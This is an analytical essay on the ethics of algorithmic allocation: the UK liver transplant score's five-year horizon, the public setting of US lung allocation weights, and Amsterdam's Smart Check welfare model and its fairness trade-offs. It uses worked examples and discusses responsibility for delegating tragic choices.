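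Almost all the difference comes from the waiting-list prediction. The post-transplant figures differ by only 26 days, because most recipients survive five years whatever their age. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although NHSBT had justified the new system by saying it would also account for survival after the operation.

The waiting-list prediction could be wrong. Doctors used to transplant the sickest patients first, so many patients left the waiting-list records just before they would have died. The records of those who remained make waiting look safer than it is. For the original models, the statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to patients who resembled those who had left. If the correction worked less well for young patients, who may have been transplanted earlier in their illness, the model would overestimate how long they can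 wait. Better data could fix that error, but the choice of five years is not a prediction error.

### Five years or twenty-five

Suppose that one liver would suit two patients, aged 30 and 62. The figures below are invented.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next 5, with transplant | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Years alive in the next 5, without | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| **Gain over 5 years** | **1.2** | **2.2** |
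| Years alive in the next 25, with transplant | 19 | 11 |
| Years alive in the next 25, without | 5 | 3 |
| **Gain over 25 years** | **14** | **8** |

The 62-year-old gains more over five years, but the 30-year-old gains more over 25 years. Each patient's predicted survival curves are the same in both comparisons, and only the period for counting benefit differs.

A time horizon is therefore a trade-off weight. The five-year score gives full weight to every day before the fifth anniversary and none to any day after it. Suppose instead that each year after the fifth counted for a fraction v of a year before it. The 30-year-old gains 12.8 years after year five and the 62-year-old gains 5.8, so their scores would be 1.2 + 12.8v and 2.2 + 5.8v, which are equal when v = 1/7. The younger patient gets the liver if v is higher than that. The five-year score sets v to zero, though few people would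 say that the later years are worth nothing.

A longer horizon also favours one group. Young people benefit almost automatically because they have more years left to gain, even though the 62-year-old in the example would die much sooner without the liver. Someone who thinks the first duty is to prevent imminent deaths has a reason to prefer a short horizon. By that standard, the scheme has made a real achievement, since the death rate on the waiting list has become roughly equal across age groups since it began. The belief that everybody should have a chance at a full life is a reason to prefer a long horizon. The committee can use medical evidence to estimate how many years each patient is likely to gain, but not to decide which of these views is right.

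### Why five years

A patient group raised the problem during the 2015 consultation. In a passage that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group said that a five-year cap underestimates what young people gain, and that the proposal did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying. It also pointed out that a long wait can deprive a young adult of a career or a family.

The scheme's developers, quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, said they chose five years because that much follow-up data was readily available and longer records were not. The lack of longer records is a sensible reason to distrust a 25-year forecast, especially as treatments change. But it does not justify choosing five years in particular, because waiting-list records become sparse long before then. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years. In 2021 a working group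 found so little evidence beyond two years that it built new baseline curves from published research on similar patients.

The group used outside estimates to fill a gap in its records so that the curve would reach five years. It could have used the same method to make a rough allowance for later years. That allowance would have been uncertain, but almost certainly better than leaving those years out, which in effect estimates their benefit at zero.

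### Patients with cancer

The committee did revise the score for another group, patients with liver cancer. Soon after the launch, the scheme's monitoring committee noticed that few of these patients were receiving offers, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records. The waiting-list models predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the two models were built from different groups of patients, and those with cancer may have been healthier in other ways. The coefficients looked reasonable within each model, so the implausible result became apparent only when someone compared the two models' predictions. Attia, Rowe and colleagues later took up the problem in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*,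 2023) and argued for algorithms that patients and clinicians can readily understand.

According to a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, a reply in *The Lancet* defended the score by arguing that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify some delay for them, but it does not justify a general prediction that cancer lengthens life.

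A working group of six specialists from transplant hospitals and two NHSBT statisticians then ran 14 simulations on data from 2018–19. The results are in a second paper for the committee, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). Cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the people registered and received 12 per cent of the transplants. They ranked first for 2 per cent of livers under some technical settings and for 24 per cent under others. These settings included which year's patients supplied the baseline curve. The estimated number of deaths varied much less, staying between 42 and 52.

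The group could not choose a version on survival figures alone, so it also considered whether cancer patients would get a fair share of livers. It rejected versions that gave them too few or too many. The version it recommended put cancer patients first for 15 per cent of livers. The group estimated that this version would produce 3,886 patient-years, compared with 4,086 under the existing score. The specialists apparently thought that fairer access for cancer patients justified that loss, or that the old estimate was not worth defending.

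The paper noted that the change would also send more livers to older people, because cancer patients tend to be older. People aged 60 or over made up 33 per cent of those registered and 38 per cent of those who received livers. In the recommended simulation, they would have made up 45 per cent of recipients. The group described this as a result of more equitable access for cancer patients and proposed nothing to offset it.

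According to Narayanan and colleagues, NHSBT revised the score in 2022. The shorter list of inputs in the 2025 policy is consistent with the recommendation. Mehew and colleagues still described the score as part of the scheme in July 2026. The 2021 proposal had kept the five-year period. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data or constraining the age distribution of recipients. They are less keen on removing age from the inputs, because the fault lies in what the score measures. In the cancer revision, the committee had already adjusted a score when it judged the distribution of livers unfair.

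### Handing a tragic choice to a machine

NHSBT told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. Both claims are true. If the decisions are difficult because every possible rule lets somebody die, perhaps it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for the rule.

Danaher develops a version of this thought, calling a choice *tragic* when two obligations or values conflict and no decision can satisfy or reconcile them. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients still owes something to the other. Following Bernard Williams, Danaher compares moral conflicts to choosing between two holidays, where someone may go on wanting the one they missed. Conflicts between beliefs are different, because someone who finds out that they were married on a Saturday simply stops believing it was a Friday. A critic might reply that counting life-years shows which patient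 to save. Danaher answers that reasonable people remain unsure whether that is the right way to count, and that this uncertainty alone is enough to leave regret.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can pretend that it isn't tragic, which he calls *illusionism*, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to somebody else. Handing it to another person only shifts the burden to them. Danaher thinks handing it to a machine reduces the burden, because a machine feels no distress. This works only if everyone accepts the resulting responsibility gap and does not trace the outcome back to whoever decided to use the machine. He thinks much of the relief comes from people no longer seeing the choice as theirs.

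Danaher attaches conditions to delegation. The choice must be truly tragic, and people must have good grounds to think that the system is reliable and addresses the moral trade-offs. They should discuss openly beforehand whether delegation is worth the loss of human judgement, and they should not delegate so often that they lose the habit of making moral decisions.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for its result. Danaher gives three replies. Delegating can be the right decision whatever the outcome, as when two farmers let an arbitrator divide a disputed field. An awareness of tragedy should also make people slower to blame those who delegate. Finally, nobody should be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, so delegation loses nothing of value. The last reply is the strongest, but it makes the machine largely unnecessary, because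 it would be just as unfair to blame a doctor who made the same choice without one.

A second objection is that powerful organisations will abuse the excuse. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering*, in which someone obscures their responsibility by passing a decision through a machine that seems neutral or too complex to question. Danaher reports their example of Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its system after advertisers were able to target antisemites, although it controlled the system and profited from the advertising. He answers that delegation hides nothing improper if nobody ought to have been responsible anyway. He accepts that dishonest people could call a choice tragic to escape blame, and relies on open discussion beforehand to catch them. If delegation causes serious unexpected harm, he would compensate the victims from a social insurance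 fund.

The liver scheme does not look like the kind of laundering seen at Facebook. Nobody profited from the five-year limit, and Narayanan and colleagues credit the developers with doing their best to save lives. But a patient who is told that she would not understand the algorithm is less likely to ask who chose five years and why, even if nobody meant this as an excuse.

The third objection is that machines make tragic trade-offs harder to ignore, because somebody has to write them down. Danaher grants that this can happen, but says designers can build a system that balances many considerations without revealing how, as human judges often do. He thinks this may be preferable in a tragic case. His answer does not work for a time horizon, because someone would still have to set the number of years to count even if NHSBT replaced its regressions with a neural network that nobody could read.

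### Can the committee be relieved too?

Danaher's argument fits the specialists at transplant centres who once had to decide which of their own patients got a liver and which kept waiting. Under the scheme, they can truthfully tell a patient that they did not rank anyone. The surgeon still decides whether to accept an offer, but no longer has to compare the claims of two people they know. That seems a real gain, and it would be wrong to blame the surgeon for the order of the list.

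The Liver Advisory Group, by contrast, never left the choice between younger and older patients to a machine, because the five-year limit had settled much of it before the computer ranked any patients. In Danaher's example of the farmers, the committee corresponds to the arbitrator. The farmers can stop arguing about the field because the arbitrator has taken on the task of dividing it fairly, so the arbitrator cannot then disclaim responsibility for the division.

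The scheme also fails one of his conditions here, because it leaves out a young person's later years. A system that addresses the trade-off between those years and an older person's next few would have to give both some weight. If the developers picked five years mainly because the records were convenient, they may not have seen it as a moral choice, which is closer to what Danaher calls illusionism than to delegation.

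His point about blame still helps the committee. Any horizon would have led to some patients' deaths, and a careful person could have defended five years as putting imminent deaths first. Few people would deserve resentment for choosing it on those grounds. The case for blame rests on the 2015 warning. The committee did not have to agree with the patient group, but it had been told which patients would lose and why, so it cannot claim that the effect was unforeseeable. Whether its members were at fault depends on how seriously they considered the objection, and Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the committee did not act on it.

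The committee is answerable for its choice whether or not that question is settled. Sarah Meredith could accept that livers are scarce, that somebody must lose, and that no one wished her harm, and still want to know why her sixth year of survival counted for nothing. Only the committee could tell her, and it can change the number of years counted at either of its two meetings a year. It could also ask the public how much those later years should count, as the US organisation that allocates donated lungs has done with its own weights.

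## Lung transplants in the US: setting weights in public

The UK's liver committee decided how many years of a patient's life would count, and patients had to work out the effect for themselves. In the United States, anyone can look up the weights that help decide who gets the first offer of a donated lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for allocating organs, consulted the public before it adopted these weights in March 2023. Its Board of Directors voted to change them in November 2025, but consulted the public afterwards.

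### How the score works

OPTN used to sort lung patients into groups and rank them by medical score only within each group. One group might contain everyone with the donor's blood type who was waiting within 250 nautical miles, all of whom would come before a dying patient 260 nautical miles away. OPTN (2021) explained, when it established the new system, that a single *composite allocation score* would remove these boundaries and that lungs would be the first organ to use one.

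The score runs from 0 to 100 and has five parts. The last column shows the weights in force since 7 May 2026.

| Part | What earns points | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Few expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival | Many expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage | A blood type, antibodies or a height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
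| Access | Joining the list before the age of 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

According to OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, a formula for each attribute turns the patient's situation into a rating between 0 and 1. A computer multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight, and the score is the sum of the results. The survival predictions come from the same kind of statistical model as those in the UK liver score. The UK score subtracts one prediction from the other, whereas the American score gives each its own weight.

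The shape of a rating formula can matter as much as the weight. If a patient can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency rating is

(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

Under the current weights, a patient whose expected survival without a transplant falls from 30 days to 20 gains 1.7 points, while a fall from 340 days to 330 adds only 0.1. OPTN chose this curve for the urgency rating to separate the most urgent patients from one another. The post-transplant survival rating is a straight line, so every expected day in the first five years counts equally.

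Anyone can use the weights to calculate how OPTN trades one goal against another. Having once donated an organ earns 4.72 points, the same as an extra year of predicted survival after the transplant. Joining the list before 18 earns 18.89 points, the same as four extra years of predicted survival. Someone who joins on their eighteenth birthday gets none of those points, so the points would not help the young adults who wait longest in the UK.

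### Two patients and one pair of lungs

Suppose a donor with type O blood dies and two patients could use the lungs. Patient A has type O blood and is in a hospital 600 nautical miles away. She can expect to live 160 days of the next year without a transplant, and 1,200 of the first 1,826 days after one. Patient B has type A blood, is 40 miles away, and can expect to live 250 and 1,450 days over the same periods. Both are adults who have never donated an organ. They score the same for height and antibodies, so the table leaves those points out.

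| | A, before May 2026 | B, before | A, now | B, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5.3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Survival | 16.4 | 19.9 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Efficiency | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| **Total** | **34.8** | **32.0** | **35.0** | **35.5** |

Patient A would have received the first offer under the old rules, and patient B receives it now, although neither patient's health has changed.

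OPTN changed the efficiency weight and the distance formula together, and in this example both changes were needed to reverse the order. With the new formula, B overtakes A once the efficiency weight passes about 13.7, whereas with the old formula the weight would have had to reach almost 22.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the old and new formulas for scoring distance. The old one spread its points over more than 5,000 miles, although lungs rarely travel more than 1,000. The new one reduces points steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. A patient at 1,000 miles was already behind an otherwise identical patient at 400 miles, and the new formula widened that gap from the equivalent of 92 days of predicted survival to 696 days. The published weight on efficiency rose by half while the gap grew more than sevenfold, so a patient who read only the list of weights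 would badly underestimate the change.

### From comparisons to weights

OPTN (2020) lists two main ways of finding out what people want from an allocation system. One is the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, in which people compare goals two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. If someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as efficiency, then to be consistent they should say that urgency matters six times as much as efficiency. This gives weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If they say four times instead, the method produces compromise weights of about 56, 32 and 12 per cent. OPTN also published the design in a paper by Alcorn (2020), *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, and asked for comments between 4 August and 1 October 2020.

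The other method, *revealed preference*, finds the weights that best reproduce past decisions. In *A Revealed Preference Analysis to Develop a Composite Score* (2023), Wood, Paquin and Tilley applied it to the American rules for livers, as Stewart and colleagues had done for lungs. They used the rankings that the rules produced in 2021, including 12,171 for livers from most adult donors under 70. For those livers, having exactly the donor's blood type was worth about 22 points on the scale of medical urgency, which runs from 6 to 40 for adults. Being 1,000 nautical miles further away subtracted only 1.3 points. Being a child added less than 3 points for those livers, but 28 for livers from donors under 11.

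These exchange rates are averages. The old liver rules also sorted patients into groups, so an extra mile could have no effect within a boundary but a large effect at its edge. When Wood and colleagues used their weights to predict the rankings, agreement was typically between 0.6 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weights also reflect only the old rules, so a committee that thinks those rules were unfair has no reason to copy their exchange rates.

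According to Valapour and colleagues, OPTN at first gave biological disadvantage 15 per cent of the lung score and access 20 per cent, based on several rounds of revealed-preference analysis. The lung committee, which consists of transplant specialists and community representatives, wanted more evidence before it set the weights for urgency, survival and efficiency. Valapour and colleagues therefore simulated how different weights would affect deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants and the transplant hospitals. The final score gave access 25 per cent instead of the 20 per cent chosen after the earlier analysis.

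Full simulations take time, so a committee that can run only a few has to guess which weights are worth testing. In *Ethics-by-design*, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) describe a tool, illustrated with organ transplants, that uses machine learning and optimisation to explore many possible policies. A committee can use it to estimate how many more deaths a fairer distribution would cause, and can change its mind after seeing the answer. Papalexopoulos and colleagues want people without technical training to be able to base their value judgements on such trade-offs.

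The committee uses machine learning to help it set the weights, not to rank patients. Coyle thinks machine learning forces institutions to state their aims, but OPTN's score is simple arithmetic and its aims are public anyway. Opacity could still matter if the tool wrongly predicted a weight's effect, because the committee would then choose that weight with a mistaken idea of who would lose out.

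### Do people have weights to give?

These methods work best if people already have fairly settled views about how much each value matters. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 about who should receive a kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients were relevant, then compared pairs of patients and explained their choices.

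Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. Ten used thresholds or other rules under which a factor mattered more in some ranges than in others. Many standard methods would miss these patterns because they assume that a person's preferences are stable and that each extra unit of a factor is worth the same. Keswani and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people gave different answers when they saw the same moral dilemma twice.

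Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and none of the participants was setting national policy. Changing one's mind isn't necessarily a defect, since people should be able to revise an answer when they think of a new consideration. Still, the findings make a quick survey a poor basis for a weight, and are a reason to show people the consequences and then ask them again, as the tool of Papalexopoulos and colleagues allows. The lung score can also represent some of the more complicated rules. Its urgency curve, which someone had to choose, makes a day matter more when a patient has few left.

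Disagreement between people is harder to deal with. The participants valued different facts about patients and combined them in different ways. If half of the public would give urgency 40 points and survival 10, and the other half would do the reverse, the average is 25 points each, which neither half wants. The average may be a fair compromise, but calling it the public's view would be misleading.

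### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think that some pairs of values are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is worth more than the other and they are not worth exactly the same. Suppose a member of the lung committee can't say whether a child or a former kidney donor has the stronger claim. If the claims were exactly equal, a small advantage, such as one more week of expected survival for the child, should settle the matter. If the member still can't choose, the claims were not equal. On this view, there is no correct number of points for having donated a kidney, however many people the committee asks.

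The usual reply is that someone has to get the lungs, so any consistent rule fixes how much one factor counts against another, even if nobody states it. The old liver rules gave no explicit value for a matching blood type, but they ranked patients roughly as if it were worth 22 points of urgency. Refusing to trade one factor for another also sets a weight. Under the old grouped system for lungs, no amount of urgency could move a patient into a higher group, so group membership had infinite weight relative to urgency.

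This is a good argument for writing the rate down, but it doesn't refute Raz. He could accept that every allocation rule implies a rate and still deny that there is a single correct rate. A court that awards $50,000 for a lost finger hasn't discovered what a finger is worth. If Raz is right, the committee can't defend 4.72 points as a measurement, and has to explain why it chose that number from a range of reasonable ones.

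The committee member might also be undecided only because they are uncertain, and more reflection might produce a ratio. The committee doesn't need to settle this dispute before it allocates a lung, but it needs a way of choosing that people can accept without agreeing on the answer.

### What happened after the launch

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, finds that patients have been more likely to receive a transplant under the new score and less likely to die waiting. Short-term survival after transplants has not worsened, and access appears to have improved for women and short people. These improvements may not all be due to the score, because hospitals have also been using more lungs from donors whose hearts had stopped, which would increase transplants under any rule.

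Some predictions were wrong. In its original proposal, OPTN expected fewer lungs to need a flight, but according to the review, lungs travel further. The score also harmed patients with type O blood. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of all donors, while patients of every other type can accept type O lungs too. The old rules had protected type O patients from this competition by favouring patients with exactly the donor's blood type.

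In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplants for type O patients fell unexpectedly after March 2023 because the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing that priority. On 27 September 2023 OPTN raised these patients' blood-type points to the full 5. The change improved their transplant rate, but according to the review they are still at a disadvantage.

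The committee had meant to help patients who match few donors, so the original mistake looks more like a failure of prediction than indifference. OPTN noticed it quickly because it was monitoring transplant rates by blood type, and could correct it by changing a published number. An annual check might have left type O patients waiting several more months.

Similar scores for other organs are taking longer. Wood and colleagues did their analysis because officials were preparing one for livers, but in November 2025 the Board was still discussing whether to resume paused work on scores for other organs.

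### The emergency change

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that hospitals and the organisations that recover organs were departing from the ranked list for lungs more often. The rise coincided with the new score. When lungs travel further and more hospitals appear near the top of the list, placing the lungs takes longer, and staff may skip ahead to someone who can use them quickly.

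The Board asked the lung committee for a proposal by 20 November (OPTN, 2025). Three days before the deadline, a member asked for more time because the latest figures showed that such departures were already falling. An HRSA representative replied that the scoring system existed partly to make adjustments easier (OPTN, 2025).

The committee had time for only limited simulations, which suggested that an efficiency weight above 15 would increase deaths on the waiting list. At 15, a new distance formula would shorten journeys and avoid most of the harm to children and type O patients, but short patients would remain at particular risk. According to the minutes in OPTN (2025), every member was uncomfortable with changing the system then, but the committee voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that this would be the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting. Patient groups later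 said that the committee had unanimously opposed the change, which overstates what the minutes record. The Board approved the change by 30 votes to 2.

The Board's best defence is that the weights can't protect patients if hospitals ignore the list. A type O patient gains little from 5 points if the lungs go to someone further down. The Board also doubted whether the improvement would last once hospitals felt less closely watched. But simulations can't show how much more closely staff will follow the list if journeys are shorter, and OPTN itself says the change won't completely solve the problem.

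The Board made room for the extra efficiency points by cutting every other weight in the same proportion, about 5.6 per cent. This took points from type O patients two years after OPTN had decided that they needed more, even though a proportional cut may look neutral. Sinha wants the Board to reverse the change, and suggests that if it keeps the efficiency weight at 15, it should take all 5 points from the 20 for children. Many people would reject that proposal, but it shows that the Board had a choice about which patients would lose points.

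The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the emergency vote, and the public could comment until 3 July. The comment page still showed the old weights in a table headed "Current", but it also carried a note that some changes were already in effect. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, objected to the lack of evidence and to the use of the emergency procedure. The change expires after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent.

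### What consultation does to responsibility

Telling OPTN in 2020 that efficiency mattered did not make someone responsible for patient A losing the lungs to patient B. Blame requires control and knowledge, and that person could not set the weight and had little idea what it would do. OPTN kept the authority to decide, as the Board showed when it overrode its own specialists' doubts.

The people with that authority share responsibility. The Board's members voted for the change, and the committee designed it but warned against it. OPTN (2026) describes the vote as a response to a directive from HRSA, so the agency is probably an objective-setter too, although its representatives had no vote.

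Consultation can make the Board's decision more *legitimate*, meaning that even people who lose by it have reason to accept the Board's right to make it. Specialists do not learn in medical training how many miles are worth a year of life, so they have no special claim to decide that alone. A patient who loses has more reason to accept the result if people in the same position could argue their case while the decision was still open. The 2020 consultation met this condition much better than the 2026 one, though the latter was more than a formality because the Board has to vote again.

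Legitimacy also depends on who takes part. Nearly 350 people had commented through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website, which offers a template letter, before the comment period closed. Organised patients can comment this way, but someone whose doctor never refers them for a transplant has no score and is unlikely to know about the consultation. Even full participation would not justify every result, because a majority could vote to take away the points given to short patients, who are a minority.

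Setting weights in public also leaves a record, which makes it easier to judge the people who decided. The committee reported the risk to short patients before the vote, so no Board member can say it was unforeseeable. The record also contains the Board's reasons, which critics can check against what happens. In June 2026 a Board member asked when dashboards would show departures from the list separately for each organ, partly to judge the emergency change. An official replied that the dashboards were still in development (OPTN, 2026). The Board will need those figures before it votes again, because it took points from patients on the grounds that hospitals would then follow the list.

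## Welfare checks in Amsterdam: adding a fairness constraint

Amsterdam's welfare office had a harder time predicting the effects of its choices than the US lung committee, which could calculate how a new weight would change any patient's score. The office built a model to flag benefit applications for staff to investigate. It found that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, and changed it to make the error rates more equal. Tests suggested that the change had worked, but when the city used the model on new applicants in 2023, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often instead.

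Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the city's model, Smart Check, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their main article appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the figures reflect badly on the model, so it seems unlikely that anyone adjusted them.

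### A goal, a label and fifteen inputs

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home without warning, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

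Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back. According to a projection in one city document, the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model's objective was to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which an application can be without ever leading to a debt. The model learned this label from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied it subjectively. If staff had judged one ethnic group too harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

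Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that calculates each input's contribution to the score separately and then adds them up. An official could therefore see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised or lowered their score. The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

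### Four ways to count the mistakes

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens.

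These comparisons depend on how an analyst counts mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
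| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth.

City officials chose the second measure, the *false positive share*. Investigating people without cause harms them, and the officials wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They rejected the fourth measure because they thought it reflected the efficiency of the predictions rather than the harm to vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easy to measure, since investigators only need to check the people the model flags. The third measure also requires finding out how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

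An applicant who has done nothing wrong might still prefer the third measure, which gives their chance of being flagged. The percentages in the table imply that about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 per cent of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard, but it would have flagged 37 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 28 per cent of the Dutch ones. The two measures are much closer when few applications have problems, as is probably true of ordinary welfare applications.

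### Finding wrong claims within a limit

A fairness constraint turns the model's task into a *constrained objective*. The city wants to

find as many wrong claims as possible,
while investigating no more than K people,
and keeping |a − b| no greater than ε.

Here a and b are the shares of two groups that the model wrongly flags, and ε is the largest gap between them the city will accept. Without the limit K, the surest way to find wrong claims would be to investigate everybody.

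Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 200 wrong claims in the first and 100 in the second. The model catches 60 per cent of the wrong claims in each group, and half of the claims it flags are wrong. In the table, "honest" means people with correct claims, although a wrong claim may also be an honest mistake.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims caught | 120 | 60 |
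| Honest applicants flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 12% | 6% |
| Share of honest applicants wrongly flagged | 15% | 6.7% |

The model catches wrong claims equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable for both. Yet an honest applicant in group 1 is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in the other group.

If the city sets ε at zero and still investigates 360 people, it has to move some investigations from group 1 to group 2. Suppose it drops the 40 least suspicious cases in group 1, of which 12 are wrong claims, and adds the next 40 in group 2, of which eight are. The model now wrongly flags 92 people in each group. The city investigates 28 fewer honest people in group 1 and 32 more in group 2, and those 32 have a reason to ask why. Overall, it finds four fewer wrong claims and investigates four more honest people. The official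 who sets ε therefore also sets a trade-off weight, because a smaller gap means missing more wrong claims and investigating more honest people.

### Why the measures conflict

The unequal burden in the example is not a quirk of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, sets out how the measures depend on one another:

share of honest people flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

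In this formula, p is the share of the group with wrong claims, v is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of wrong claims caught. The formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, for group 1 and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 per cent, for group 2. If two groups have the same v and c but a different p, the share of honest people flagged has to differ, unless the model flags nobody wrongly or catches no wrong claims. Amsterdam's chosen measure, the false positive share, is p × (1 − v)/v × c, so it has the same problem.

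Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. One might want a score of 0.3 to mean a 30 per cent risk in every group. One might also want the average score among honest people to be the same in every group, and likewise the average among people with wrong claims. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal rates of wrong claims or the model predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of those two things is approximately true.

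The two theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow one gap without widening the others. If nine in ten flags were right instead of half, with everything else in the example unchanged, the model would wrongly flag 1.7 per cent of honest people in group 1 and 0.7 per cent in group 2. The gap would shrink from more than eight percentage points to about one. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the theorems when it compares the trade-off to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

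The theorems also take the rates of wrong claims as given. In Amsterdam, those rates came from labels that caseworkers and investigators assigned. If some of the difference in rates between groups reflected staff bias, then part of the apparent conflict between fairness measures came from bad data.

### Reweighting the past

The city applied the limit indirectly, by changing how much each past case counted in training and then checking whether the gap had closed. Suppose the records include 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 investigation-worthy cases. The remaining 60 Western cases count for less and the remaining 40 non-Western cases for more. Nationality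 then no longer predicts the label in the reweighted training data, and inputs that serve only as proxies for nationality should contribute less to the score.

This worked on past applications. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the Western and non-Western groups, and in the city's internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

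The city corrected only for nationality. It did not try to correct the bias against men, and the reweighting increased an existing bias against full-time parents. A spokesperson later said the city had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. The city ran that analysis when the reporters asked for it, so it could have done so earlier.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because the groups get smaller with each added characteristic. Sex, citizenship, parenthood and four age bands make 32 combinations. The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model in its live pilot, an average of about 50 per combination. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, an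 analyst would have to judge its fairness from about five wrongly flagged people per combination.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023, starting in April according to the city and in June according to Lighthouse Reports. Nobody lost a benefit because of a score alone. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, describes what happened after a case was flagged. One investigator checked whether the case needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision.

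Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, and people with children more often than those without. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and according to Lighthouse Reports, those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than earlier ones.

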